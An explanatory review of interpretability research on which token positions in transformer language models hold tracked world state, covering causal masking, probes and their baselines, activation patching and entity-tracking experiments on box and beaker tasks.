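# Where transformer language models hold tracked world state across token positions

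## What does it mean for a token position to carry world state?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks and a few special markers, and predicts the next token. For each token, the network computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises it many times before making the prediction. Each vector belongs to one place in the sequence, called a token position.

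Many texts, such as recipes, chess games and logs of computer commands, describe situations that change as the text goes on. To continue such a text correctly, a model needs the facts as they stand after the latest change. The vectors at some token positions must hold those facts, or the information the model derives them from. Experiments on different models and texts suggest that different positions hold this information.

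The answer matters to anyone who wants to monitor an AI agent (a language model that issues commands and reads the results) by reading its activations, the numbers inside the network, as well as its words. Reading the wrong position can yield a fact that a later event has made false, or a true fact that doesn't affect what the agent does next.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation out compactly. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes all of these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position without reference to the others. Both steps add their result to the vector already in place. If $x_i^l$ stands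 for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then one layer, minus a rescaling step, does this:

$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W^{l,h}$$

$$x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads, which gather information in parallel. The weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of a head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. The model computes these shares by comparing the vectors at the two positions, and they add up to one over all $j$. The learned matrix $W$ determines what the head copies from $j$ and how it writes the copy at $i$.

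*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. It prefers this term to the older "embedding" because the vector at one token often holds information about other tokens, which allows a position to carry world state. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has a good deal of room. In Gaperon, an open model on the Llama design with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

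In a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel between layers and between positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. So if a model uses a fact about the situation, the residual stream vectors at one or more positions must contain that fact or the information needed to compute it.

The condition $j \le i$ under the sum is the causal mask, which left-to-right models use to restrict each position to itself and earlier positions. As a result, the vector at position $i$ depends only on tokens up to $i$ after every layer. This follows by induction. Before the first layer, the vector depends on token $i$ alone. If every vector depends only on its own and earlier tokens after one layer, the same is true after the next, because attention at $i$ mixes only vectors from positions up to $i$ and the feed-forward step adds no information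 from other positions.

Two texts with the same opening therefore produce identical vectors throughout that opening, whatever comes next. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) looked for a way around this using the open model Mistral-7B. They took sentences with the same first half but different second halves, such as "She loves summer" followed by either a complaint about the heat or praise for the warm evenings. They fed in each sentence twice and averaged only the vectors for the first half of the second copy. These averages were typically more alike for sentences whose endings agreed in meaning than for sentences whose endings differed, so the vectors for a repeated opening can hold information about the ending that the vectors for its first occurrence cannot.

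### World state, and what it is not

World state means the facts that hold at a given moment in the situation a text describes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses a more precise definition from linguistics. A situation determines whether each statement of the form "x is locked" or "x contains y" is true. A text usually leaves some statements open, so it is consistent with a set of possible situations, called the information state. Across that set, each statement is true, false or unknown. A new sentence changes the set, and this can affect things the sentence doesn't mention. For example, if you pick up the key, the chest that held it may now be empty. Researchers differ in how much of this they require, and *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that what counts as an entity's state typically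 depends on the dataset.

One small world will serve as the running example. The model reads these parts as one continuous text:

- Description: "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1", and so on up to Box 6.
- First operation: "Put the watch into Box 1."
- Second operation: "Remove the jar from Box 2."
- Third operation: "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1."
- Question, which the model has to complete: "Box 1 contains the"

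The rest of the description puts a clock and a jar in Box 2, and a television, a brain, a book and a pin in Boxes 3 to 6. A correct continuation names the peach, the watch and the apple. Box 0 is now empty, Box 2 holds only the clock, and the rest is unchanged.

Kim and Schuster (2023) designed the task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. It uses seven boxes, a hundred possible objects, at most three objects per box and up to twelve operations. The wording above comes from Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who changed the sentence order in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*

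The fact that Paris is in France is not world state in this sense, because the model learned it in training and it holds before the text begins. Knowledge from training is easy to confuse with world state in experiments, because training also teaches a model what usually happens in a situation. Kim and Schuster point out that eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model that places the eggs in the bowl may have tracked nothing. The example of the brain in Box 4 avoids this problem because training gives a model no reason to expect the brain in any particular box.

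World state is more specific than a general summary of the text. A vector could encode that the passage is about household objects and boxes, or even list every object named, without encoding where anything is. In the example, the text mentions nine objects, and all except the jar remain in boxes. Tang and colleagues train separate classifiers for whether the text has mentioned an object, which box the object is in, and whether it is in the box the question asks about. For the jar, the correct answers are yes, none and no.

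*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) studies a different kind of running summary, one that depends on every step and that no single token records. Its example is a count of identical items. The apple's location is easier to track because, unlike a count, it is settled by one sentence that the model can go back to later.

### The most each position could hold

The causal mask puts a ceiling on every position in the example. The table gives it for a left-to-right model.

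| Position | Text it can draw on | The most it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Opening token | Itself | Nothing about the boxes |
| First "peach" | The apple's sentence part and "the peach" | The apple's starting box, and that there is a peach |
| The "1" after it | Everything up to the peach's box | The starting boxes of apple and peach |
| "Move" | The description and two operations | The whole state before the move, but not what will move |
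| Second "apple" | The same, plus "the apple" | That the apple is about to leave Box 0, but not where it goes |
| The "1" that ends the move | The whole story | The final contents of all seven boxes |
| The full stop after it | The whole story | The same, with the sentence closed |
| Final "the" | The story and the question | The same, and that the question concerns Box 1 |

The attention sum for the first token has only one term, with a weight of one, so the token's vector is the same in every text that starts with it. That vector therefore cannot encode how the boxes are arranged.

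The word "peach" occurs only once, before its box number, so no vector at "peach" can place the peach in Box 1 or reflect later events. In Kim and Schuster's original sentences, the box came before the object, so the vector at the object word could hold the object's location. Tang and colleagues reversed the order to prevent models from answering by simple pattern copying and to make every box number follow its object. Two experiments on nominally the same task can therefore give different results for object words solely because of word order.

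A verb comes too early to reflect the outcome of its own sentence. "Move" could hold an up-to-date state, but only as of the previous full stop. Even at the second "apple", the outcome is not yet known. When Tang and colleagues trained classifiers to read an object's status at the object word, most of the errors fell on move sentences, as expected given the causal mask.

Depth also limits how many updates the model can compute in sequence. In the formula, layer $l$ at one position reads layer $l-1$ at the others. If the state after each operation depends on the result of the previous one, each update has to happen at least one layer above the last, and a long enough chain needs more layers than the model has. The running example avoids this because its sentences name the objects they affect. Kim and Schuster also wrote a harder version that moves "the contents" of one box into another, so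 which objects move depends on what the first box holds at that point.

The remaining position is the final "the", whose last-layer vector the model uses to score every possible next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes this position as the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input, since no other position has access to all of it. But having access to information doesn't mean the vector stores it. When Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of each sentence, comparisons based on the last vector stopped working well, although that vector could still draw on every word. The ceilings in the table rule out some positions, but they don't determine what a trained model stores at the others.

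### Models that read in both directions

Without the mask, the sum runs over all positions and the ceilings disappear, so the first "peach" could reflect the last sentence of the story. The encoders of BART and T5, two older models that encode a whole input before generating from it, have no such mask. Li and colleagues tested these models with texts about beakers of coloured liquid. They wrote two texts with the same opening description, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second. Then they took the encoded first text and replaced the vectors for the opening description of the second beaker with those from the other text. The resulting mixture, in which both beakers should be empty, did not come from any real text. The instructions BART generated next were consistent with two empty beakers 57.7% of the time, and T5's were 75.4% of the time. With either unmixed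 text, the rates were at most 20.4% for BART and 37.9% for T5.

In a left-to-right model the same swap would do nothing, because the two sets of vectors would be identical.

The result is good evidence that information about later events reaches earlier words in a two-way encoder, but weaker evidence that these encoders track a sequence of changes. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the classifier results from the same beaker data and found that 87.6% of cases were trivial, either because the beaker had not changed or because it ended up empty, which can be inferred from an instruction to drain it. Accuracy on the remaining cases was 3.1%. The swap experiment also relies on draining.

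Some recent language models still read in both directions. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) builds on LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens and lets every token attend to every other. *Causal Autoregressive Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a mixed design, BD3LM, which splits the text into blocks and uses two-way attention within each block and one-way attention between blocks. In such a model, the first "peach" could reflect a later event only if both were in the same block.

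### Decodable, derivable, used

Saying that the full stop after the last operation carries the fact that the apple is in Box 1 may mean that the fact is decodable there. That is, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) can read the fact from the activation vector at that position.

Researchers who say that a token position carries world state may mean only that its vector contains the information needed to work out the state. The vector could hold "apple", "move" and "Box 1" as separate items, for example. The information needed to work out the full contents of Box 1 is spread over three sentences. A model could combine it only when asked (an on-demand state) or keep a combined result up to date as it reads (a running state). A powerful enough probe could combine the information itself, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model had done so. Li and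 colleagues used a linear probe for this reason.

Saying that a token position carries a fact may also mean that the model uses the fact, so that changing it in the activations, for instance by patching in values from another text, changes the answer. Dai and Fan found that this is separate from decodability in six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. A probe could read the running count at the last token, but editing the vector along the probe's direction didn't change the answer. Replacing the entire last-layer vector with one from another prompt did make the model produce the first token of that prompt's answer. The models were therefore using the last position, but not the part of it that the probe could read. In three of the six models, shifting the count across all the item positions from the middle layers onward also changed the answer.

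In the box task, Tang and colleagues found a signal in CodeLlama-13B, an open model for code, that an object had been removed. They could read the signal at both the object word and the box number after it, and rather better at the box number. Erasing it at the object word in the earlier layers brought the object back into the model's answers, but erasing it at the box number did not.

Whether a model uses the information at a position also depends on which output is being considered. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a small file system to track. The models were told when a file's lock was toggled but not whether the file was now locked, so they had to work out its current state from the history. When they acted without first reasoning in writing, their answer to a direct question about a lock and their choice of command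 depended on different parts of the prompt, so a position can matter much more for the answer than for the command.

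## How do researchers find where state sits, and what can mislead them?

Researchers test whether a position holds a fact by trying to read the fact from the vector there, or by changing the vector and seeing how the output changes. Both methods can point to the wrong position.

### Training a probe at each position

Take the "1" that ends the move in the box story, and ask whether its vector holds the apple's new location. The researcher generates several thousand stories of the same form, runs the model on each, and saves the vector at that token after one chosen layer. A short program that simulates the boxes supplies the correct labels. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to some of the stories and scores it on the others:

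$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot x_i^l + b_k)$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible answers, and the researcher trains only $w_k$ and $b_k$. Each layer and position gets its own classifier, because the same fact may lie along different directions in different places. This produces a grid of scores that can be compared across layers and positions. Li, Nye and Andreas used such comparisons for the words that name an object.

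A single score can mislead badly. To read the contents of the box in the question, Tang and colleagues trained 100 classifiers per layer, one for each possible object. In the running example, Box 1 ends up with three objects, so a classifier that ignores the vector and always outputs "absent" is 97% accurate. If only the nine objects mentioned in the story are counted, it is still 67% accurate, because six of them are not in Box 1. Its recall, the share of the objects in the box that it finds, is 0 out of 3. Its precision, the share of its "present" answers that are right, is undefined because it never answers "present".

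Accuracy alone can mislead with real probes too. When Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B for mentioned objects, accuracy was 88% at the box numbers in the operations and 89% at the final "the". But recall was 29% at the box numbers and 63% at "the", and precision was 13% and 57%, so about seven in eight "present" answers at the box numbers were wrong. A claim that a position holds a box's contents therefore needs support from precision and recall as well as accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the probes at the box numbers read only the last layer, and an earlier layer might do better.

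### Is the probe reading the model or doing the work itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. They called the difference in accuracy between the real task and this control task "selectivity". On ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it memorised far more but gained only 0.1 percentage points on the real task.

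Comparing locations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Token positions probably differ in the same way. The word "apple" is easy to identify from the vector at its own position, which gives a probe there more to memorise than a probe at a full stop.

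*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as the baseline check, but the measure has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random word labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. A vector that identifies the word already contains everything the random label depends on.

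For a state that changes, position is often the easier shortcut. A given box is more likely to have changed later in a story, so a probe that reads only position will beat guessing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which happens more often with vectors from earlier positions. To control for position, it shuffles the true labels among vectors from the same position, so knowing the position gives a real probe no advantage over its shuffled version. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled versions. The mean gap was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

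An untrained copy of the model is a stricter baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found "emotional" activity in a dead fish. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with entirely random weights. A simple probe on the resulting vectors still predicted whether a review was positive better than chance. Many individual correlations with sentiment also passed the usual 5% significance threshold, because the analysis deliberately did not correct for the number tested. Testing a probe at every token and layer carries the same risk. An 80-token story in a 32-layer model has 2,560 token-layer combinations, and about 128 of them would pass that threshold by chance.

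### How much do the words alone give away?

The simplest control is a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs in the story and uses nothing from the model. In the running example, the apple and the jar are the only objects mentioned twice and the only ones that left their starting box, so the classifier could identify which objects moved from word counts alone.

Static word vectors make a stronger baseline. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and a name or sentence is represented by the average of its words' vectors. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this baseline on four published claims that language models represent places, dates, pain and emotions. For places and dates, earlier researchers had trained probes on the language model's vector at the last token of a name to predict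 where a place is or when a historical figure died. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static vectors, using the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people, the same kind of linear probe, and the same split between training and test items.

The table covers test items that also have their own static vector, learned from links to their Wikipedia article. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average.

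| What the probe reads | Latitude, $R^2$ | Longitude, $R^2$ | Year of death, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Static word vectors (fastText), averaged over the name | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Static vector for the identified place or person | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, last token of the name | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token of the name | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

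Llama-2-7B does better than any static vector at locating places, but mostly by getting the country right. A predictor that assigns every place its country's average coordinates reaches about 0.96. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent from training, every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2-7B's vectors do contain some finer geography, though. After he removed everything predictable from the country, a new probe could still order places within a country, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude.

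For pain, the original study used sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger", with matched controls. Keyword counts separated the two groups with a score of 0.73, static vectors with 0.85 to 0.88, and 25 language models with 0.91 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. An independent review had concluded from the keyword result that the separation wasn't due to vocabulary. But static vectors score about halfway between keyword counts and language models, so that conclusion looks premature.

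These results affect how to interpret any probe at the last token of a name. Before the first layer, the vector there represents only the final piece of the name, and Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names into more than one piece. Llama-2-7B's vectors at that stage still reached 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. A good score at a name can therefore come largely from the word itself. The evidence for a computed state is the gain over the scores from that starting vector and from static vectors for the same names.

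Static vectors reveal little about state in the box task, because the boxes are chosen at random, but they may reveal more in an agent's log. If files with names like "passwords" are usually locked, a static vector can predict whether a file is locked. Barenholtz recommends tests in which the property differs from what the words suggest, and one is easy to write for the box task. In one story, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach starts in Box 1, and the apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. The other story swaps every 0 and 1. Both stories contain the same words in the same numbers, but the apple ends up in different boxes, so word counts and averaged static vectors can't distinguish them.

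Researchers who train their own models can also train one copy on the real texts, a second on texts with the tokens of each sequence in random order, and a third on tokens shuffled across the whole collection. The second copy can still learn which words occur together but not what their order means, and the third can learn neither. If a probe scored 85% on the first copy and 80% on the second, word co-occurrence would account for most of its success. Training three copies takes three times the compute, so this method is practical mainly for small models.

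Jin and Rinard (2024) think that a suitable comparison can answer most of these objections. In *Latent Causal Probing*, they trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program but never in between. They propose fitting two probes to the same activations, one to predict the true intermediate grids and the other to predict the grids that would result if the commands had different meanings. Because the words and their order are the same for both probes, an advantage for the true meanings must come from what the model learned, provided that the false meanings are at least as easy to read. They report that the model had learned the intermediate states. The method needs an exact simulator of the world, which is available for the box task but not for ordinary text.

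### Patching between two texts

To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching. Suppose the question in the box story becomes "The apple is in Box", and take two versions that differ in one token. In the source story the apple moves to Box 1, and in the base story it moves to Box 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

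1. Run the source story and save its vectors.
2. Run the base story and record the output.
3. Run the base story again, but overwrite the vector at one position and layer with the one saved from the source.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the source's answer, then repeat for other positions and layers.

A convenient measure of the output is the model's raw score (its logit) for "1" minus its raw score for "3". The recovered fraction is then

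$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{base}}{\text{source} - \text{base}}$$

In this example, the difference is −3 in the base run and +5 in the source run. The table shows some patches, and the values for the two halfway up the model are invented.

| Vector copied from the source story | Patched score | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Move", any layer | −3 | 0 |
| Box number that ends the move, before the first layer | +5 | 1 |
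| The same box number, halfway up | +1 | 0.5 |
| Full stop after it, halfway up | −1 | 0.25 |
| Last token of the question, after the last layer | +5 | 1 |

Three of these values follow from the set-up, regardless of what the model has learned. At "Move" the two stories haven't yet diverged, so the patch changes nothing. Patching the box number before the first layer has the same effect as changing it in the text. The last token's final vector alone determines the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching this vector, or all positions in one layer at once, always recovers the full effect. Only the values in between are evidence about where the model keeps the apple's location.

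The choice of stories limits what a patch can find. The apple moves in both versions, so the experiment can show where the model represents the destination but not where it represents that a move took place.

The measure can also mislead. A patch that merely damages the model, so that it gives both boxes equal raw scores, moves the score from −3 to 0. This gives $R = 0.375$ even though the patch transferred no information, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two raw scores separately. They still prefer the difference in raw scores to probabilities. Adding 2 to a raw score can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

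### Zeroing a position and erasing a direction

Researchers can test a position using only one text by setting vectors to zero. To test whether the position is necessary, they zero its vector at some layer, leave the others unchanged and check whether the model still answers correctly. To test whether it is sufficient, they keep its vector and zero all the others. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, ran both tests on full stops and question marks in models fine-tuned to answer logic questions.

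Replacing a position's vector with zeros can itself distort the result, because an all-zero vector probably never occurred in training and the later layers still have to compute something from it. At layer 4 of GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues found that accuracy was high when they kept only the question mark, but low when they kept every token except the full stops. Accuracy fell gradually as they restored more of the other tokens, which they suggest "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the reason, a position that is sufficient alone may not be sufficient when other tokens are also kept.

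Replacing a vector with its average over many texts is a little better than zeroing it, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a second text in most situations. Zeroing has the advantage of not needing a matched pair of texts. Chauhan and colleagues also ran patching experiments on the same models, so their conclusions don't depend on zeroing alone.

Redundant copies of the state cause a different error. If the box number and the full stop after it both hold the apple's location, and the model can answer from either, then disabling one changes little and neither looks necessary. Copying the vector at either position from a correct run into a faulty one restores the answer, so this test can find both. If the model needs both positions together, disabling either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats redundancy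 as a basic obstacle to causal explanation, since different accounts of the same behaviour can each pass the test. Heimersheim and Nanda are less worried. They cite an estimate that backup components compensate for about 70% of a lost effect, which leaves about 30% for the experimenter to see.

Erasure is more selective than zeroing, because it removes one direction and keeps the rest of the vector. If $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the erased vector is

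$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

With $x = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product $x \cdot v$ is 2 and the result is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. The researcher can then check whether a freshly trained probe still finds the fact, and whether the model's answer changes. Both checks need a comparison with random directions, because removing any direction might do some harm. Barenholtz made this comparison for the first check. Removing the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that static vectors could predict cut $R^2$ for latitude and longitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing the same amount of variation along random directions had little effect. If the model's answer doesn't change after an erasure, the model may still hold the fact in another direction or at another position.

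### Patching only part of a vector

Patching can be just as selective. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that copying only the component along it from source to base produces the answer the researcher wants. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test even though the model never uses it. The paper's toy network turns an input $x$ into three internal numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally depends only on the third.

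Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, changes the internal numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what an input of 5 would produce, even though the patch leaves the third number unchanged and only that number normally affects the output. The patch uses the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

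Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for such illusions also rejects good directions. The test keeps only the part of a direction that can affect the next layer and checks whether the patch still works. The test lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8 for the third number, even though that number does carry the input. They also found the evidence from real models weak, because the learned directions in GPT-2's feed-forward layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They interpret this result as a failure to find anything.

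The two sides partly agree. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that GPT-2 does use, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the problem than the inside of a feed-forward layer. Most searches for the position of a fact patch the residual stream, often replacing the whole vector. The model did produce that vector in another run, though its combination with the surrounding vectors may be new. Mixing parts of two vectors is riskier. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that if all natural vectors lie within distance $r$ of the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside. They found that several common methods produce vectors outside the natural range, though many of these are harmless because later layers ignore the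 difference.

How often the harmful kind occurs depends partly on how hard one searches. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence. For the types that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS's successes on a grammar task relied on such activity when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information and let it search at the final token. Their check can also miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

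Patching a learned direction can even appear to have a larger effect than patching the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz found this for a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where patching the entire final vector gives $R = 1$ and patching one direction learned by DAS gave $R = 3$. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part contributes 3, the rest must contribute about −2. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the whole vector's effect instead of maximizing the effect. A high $R$ for a learned direction is therefore hard to interpret without the $R$ for the whole vector at the same position.

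## Is an entity's state stored at the words that name it?

If a model tracks what is in the third beaker, an obvious place to store the answer is at the words "the third beaker". Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) provided the first evidence for this idea, and *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) traces the study of entity tracking in language models to their paper. They studied BART-base and T5-base, which are small models (139 and 220 million parameters) with encoders that read in both directions.

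### Beakers and a text adventure

Li and colleagues used two kinds of text. In Alchemy, a fixed opening lists the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 2 red"), followed by human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix specific beakers. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a text adventure game that describe a room, then give the player's commands and the game's replies. Some facts in TextWorld remain unknown because the player hasn't looked everywhere. The researchers fine-tuned each model to continue these texts, froze it, and trained a probe on the encoder's vectors.

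The probe has three parts:

- The proposition embedder turns a possible fact into a vector. It runs a sentence such as "the third beaker has 2 blue" through the same encoder and averages the resulting vectors.
- The localizer picks the tokens of the story to read and averages their vectors. For a beaker it picks the eight tokens of the opening description, and for a TextWorld object it picks every mention.
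- The classifier compares the two vectors and decides whether the fact holds.

In Alchemy the classifier picks the amount $v$ and colour $c$ that best match the localizer's vector $\ell_b$ for beaker $b$:

$$(\hat v, \hat c) = \arg\max_{v,c}\; e_{b,v,c} \cdot (W \ell_b + u)$$

Here $e_{b,v,c}$ is the vector for the sentence "beaker $b$ has $v$ $c$", and training sets only $W$ and $u$. In TextWorld a similar formula scores each statement as true, false or unknown. Because the localizer is a separate part, the researchers could train the same kind of probe on other tokens.

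With T5, the probe recovered the complete state in 14.3% of Alchemy cases and 53.8% of TextWorld cases. It recovered the full state of single entities far more often, for 75.5% of beakers and 96.9% of TextWorld entities. The two Alchemy figures are consistent, since seven independent guesses that are each correct 75.5% of the time would all be correct about 14% of the time.

This result has to be judged against the baselines. Always answering with a beaker's starting contents is right 62.7% of the time, and a probe on an encoder with random weights reached 64.9%. In TextWorld, Kim and Schuster found that giving each statement its most common answer from the training data, without reading the story, is right 88.5% of the time. Some statements never change. For example, the chest of drawers is in the bedroom in every game.

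The probe may have been reading little more than what a beaker started with and whether something had emptied it. With BART, it was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that no instruction had changed and 44.6% of those that an instruction had changed. Every wrong answer was either the beaker's starting contents (36.8%) or "empty" (63.2%). Kim and Schuster's reanalysis found almost no correct answers when neither of these was right.

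That doesn't prove the encoders contain nothing more. Li and colleagues also trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same vectors. It got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe on BART. The vectors may hold the updated contents in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the decoder may have carried out the instructions itself. The probe's accuracy also depends on how the candidate facts are encoded. When they replaced the sentence vectors with a hand-built code for position, colour and amount, accuracy per beaker fell from 75.0% to 45.7%.

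*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds that even models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities, in stories closer to natural prose than the beaker texts.

### Which words of the description?

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each word of the opening description to see where the readable information was. The table shows the percentage of beakers whose final contents each probe got right, with "the third beaker has 4 blue" as an example of the description. In the last two rows, the probe had to find the third beaker's contents at words describing the fourth.

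| Word the probe reads | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 39.4 | 42.1 |
| "third" | 41.4 | 58.1 |
| "beaker" (two tokens) | 42.1, 41.5 | 42.4, 40.7 |
| "has" | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| "4" | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| "blue" | 74.3 | 67.9 |
| Comma | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| Amount in the fourth beaker | 35.7 | 32.4 |
| Colour in the fourth beaker | 34.5 | 32.9 |

The scores at the fourth beaker are close to 32.4%, the score a probe gets by always giving the most common final state. Because these encoders are two-way, the fourth beaker's words could hold the third beaker's contents, but the models learned to keep the information near the beaker it concerns. This is the paper's best evidence that an entity's state is stored near the words that name it.

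Even if an entity's state is stored within its description, it may not be stored at its name. The words that name the beaker score poorly, except for "third" in T5, and the colour word, which describes the starting contents, scores best. When the instructions were generated from a template instead of written by people, BART's information was spread more evenly over the description, including the name. Which word holds the most information may therefore depend on the training text as well as on the model.

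The probe scores at "has", 58.5% and 64.8%, require information from later words. "Has" comes before "4 blue", so a left-to-right model would have no information there about even the beaker's initial contents, and a probe should do little better than 32.4%. The scores don't require information from later instructions, because predicting that the beaker still holds its initial "4 blue" would already give 62.7%.

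The same comparison for the colour word puts BART 11.6 points above the no-change baseline and T5 5.2 points above it. Roughly, only this excess depends on the instructions that follow the opening description, since the rest of the score can come from the description alone.

### Reading from the wrong object, and from the last mention

TextWorld objects have no fixed description, so Li and colleagues tested locality by pairing objects at random. They trained a probe to predict the state of one object from the vectors at mentions of the other, for example whether the chest is open from mentions of the old key. They used only cases in which the text mentions both objects. The table gives percentages.

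| Where the probe reads | Whole states, BART | Whole states, T5 | Entities, BART | Entities, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 48.7 | 53.8 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| First mention | 49.6 | 51.5 | 93.6 | 95.9 |
| Last mention | 55.1 | 58.6 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Right object, paired cases | 50.2 | 53.8 | 91.3 | 94.6 |
| Wrong object, paired cases | 50.2 | 50.4 | 88.9 | 93.2 |

Reading from the wrong object lowers the probe's score by about 1 to 3 points, and doesn't lower it for whole states in BART. The encoders may spread each fact widely over the text, which is possible because they are two-way. Another explanation, made plausible by the 88.5% baseline, is that most of the answers are so predictable that it hardly matters where the probe reads. TextWorld therefore offers much weaker support for locality than Alchemy does.

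Reading an entity's state from its last mention works better than reading it from the first, by 5.5 points for whole states in BART and 7.1 in T5. It also works better than using the average over all mentions, so including the earlier ones makes the reading worse. The difference between the first and last mentions is modest because in these encoders even the first mention of a chest can reflect what the player does to it later.

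A relation such as "the key is in the chest" involves two things, so it might be stored at either name. A probe on T5 recovered all the relations in a state 55.5% of the time when it read one object of each pair and 54.4% when it read both. A probe on BART did better with both (49.6%) than with one (41.4%). A fact about the key may therefore be readable at "chest".

### What carries over to left-to-right models

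The strongest support for the idea that a beaker's description holds its state comes from the experiment that swapped in vectors from a text where the second beaker had been drained. The swap raised the share of T5's continuations consistent with an empty second beaker from 40.8% to 84.5%.

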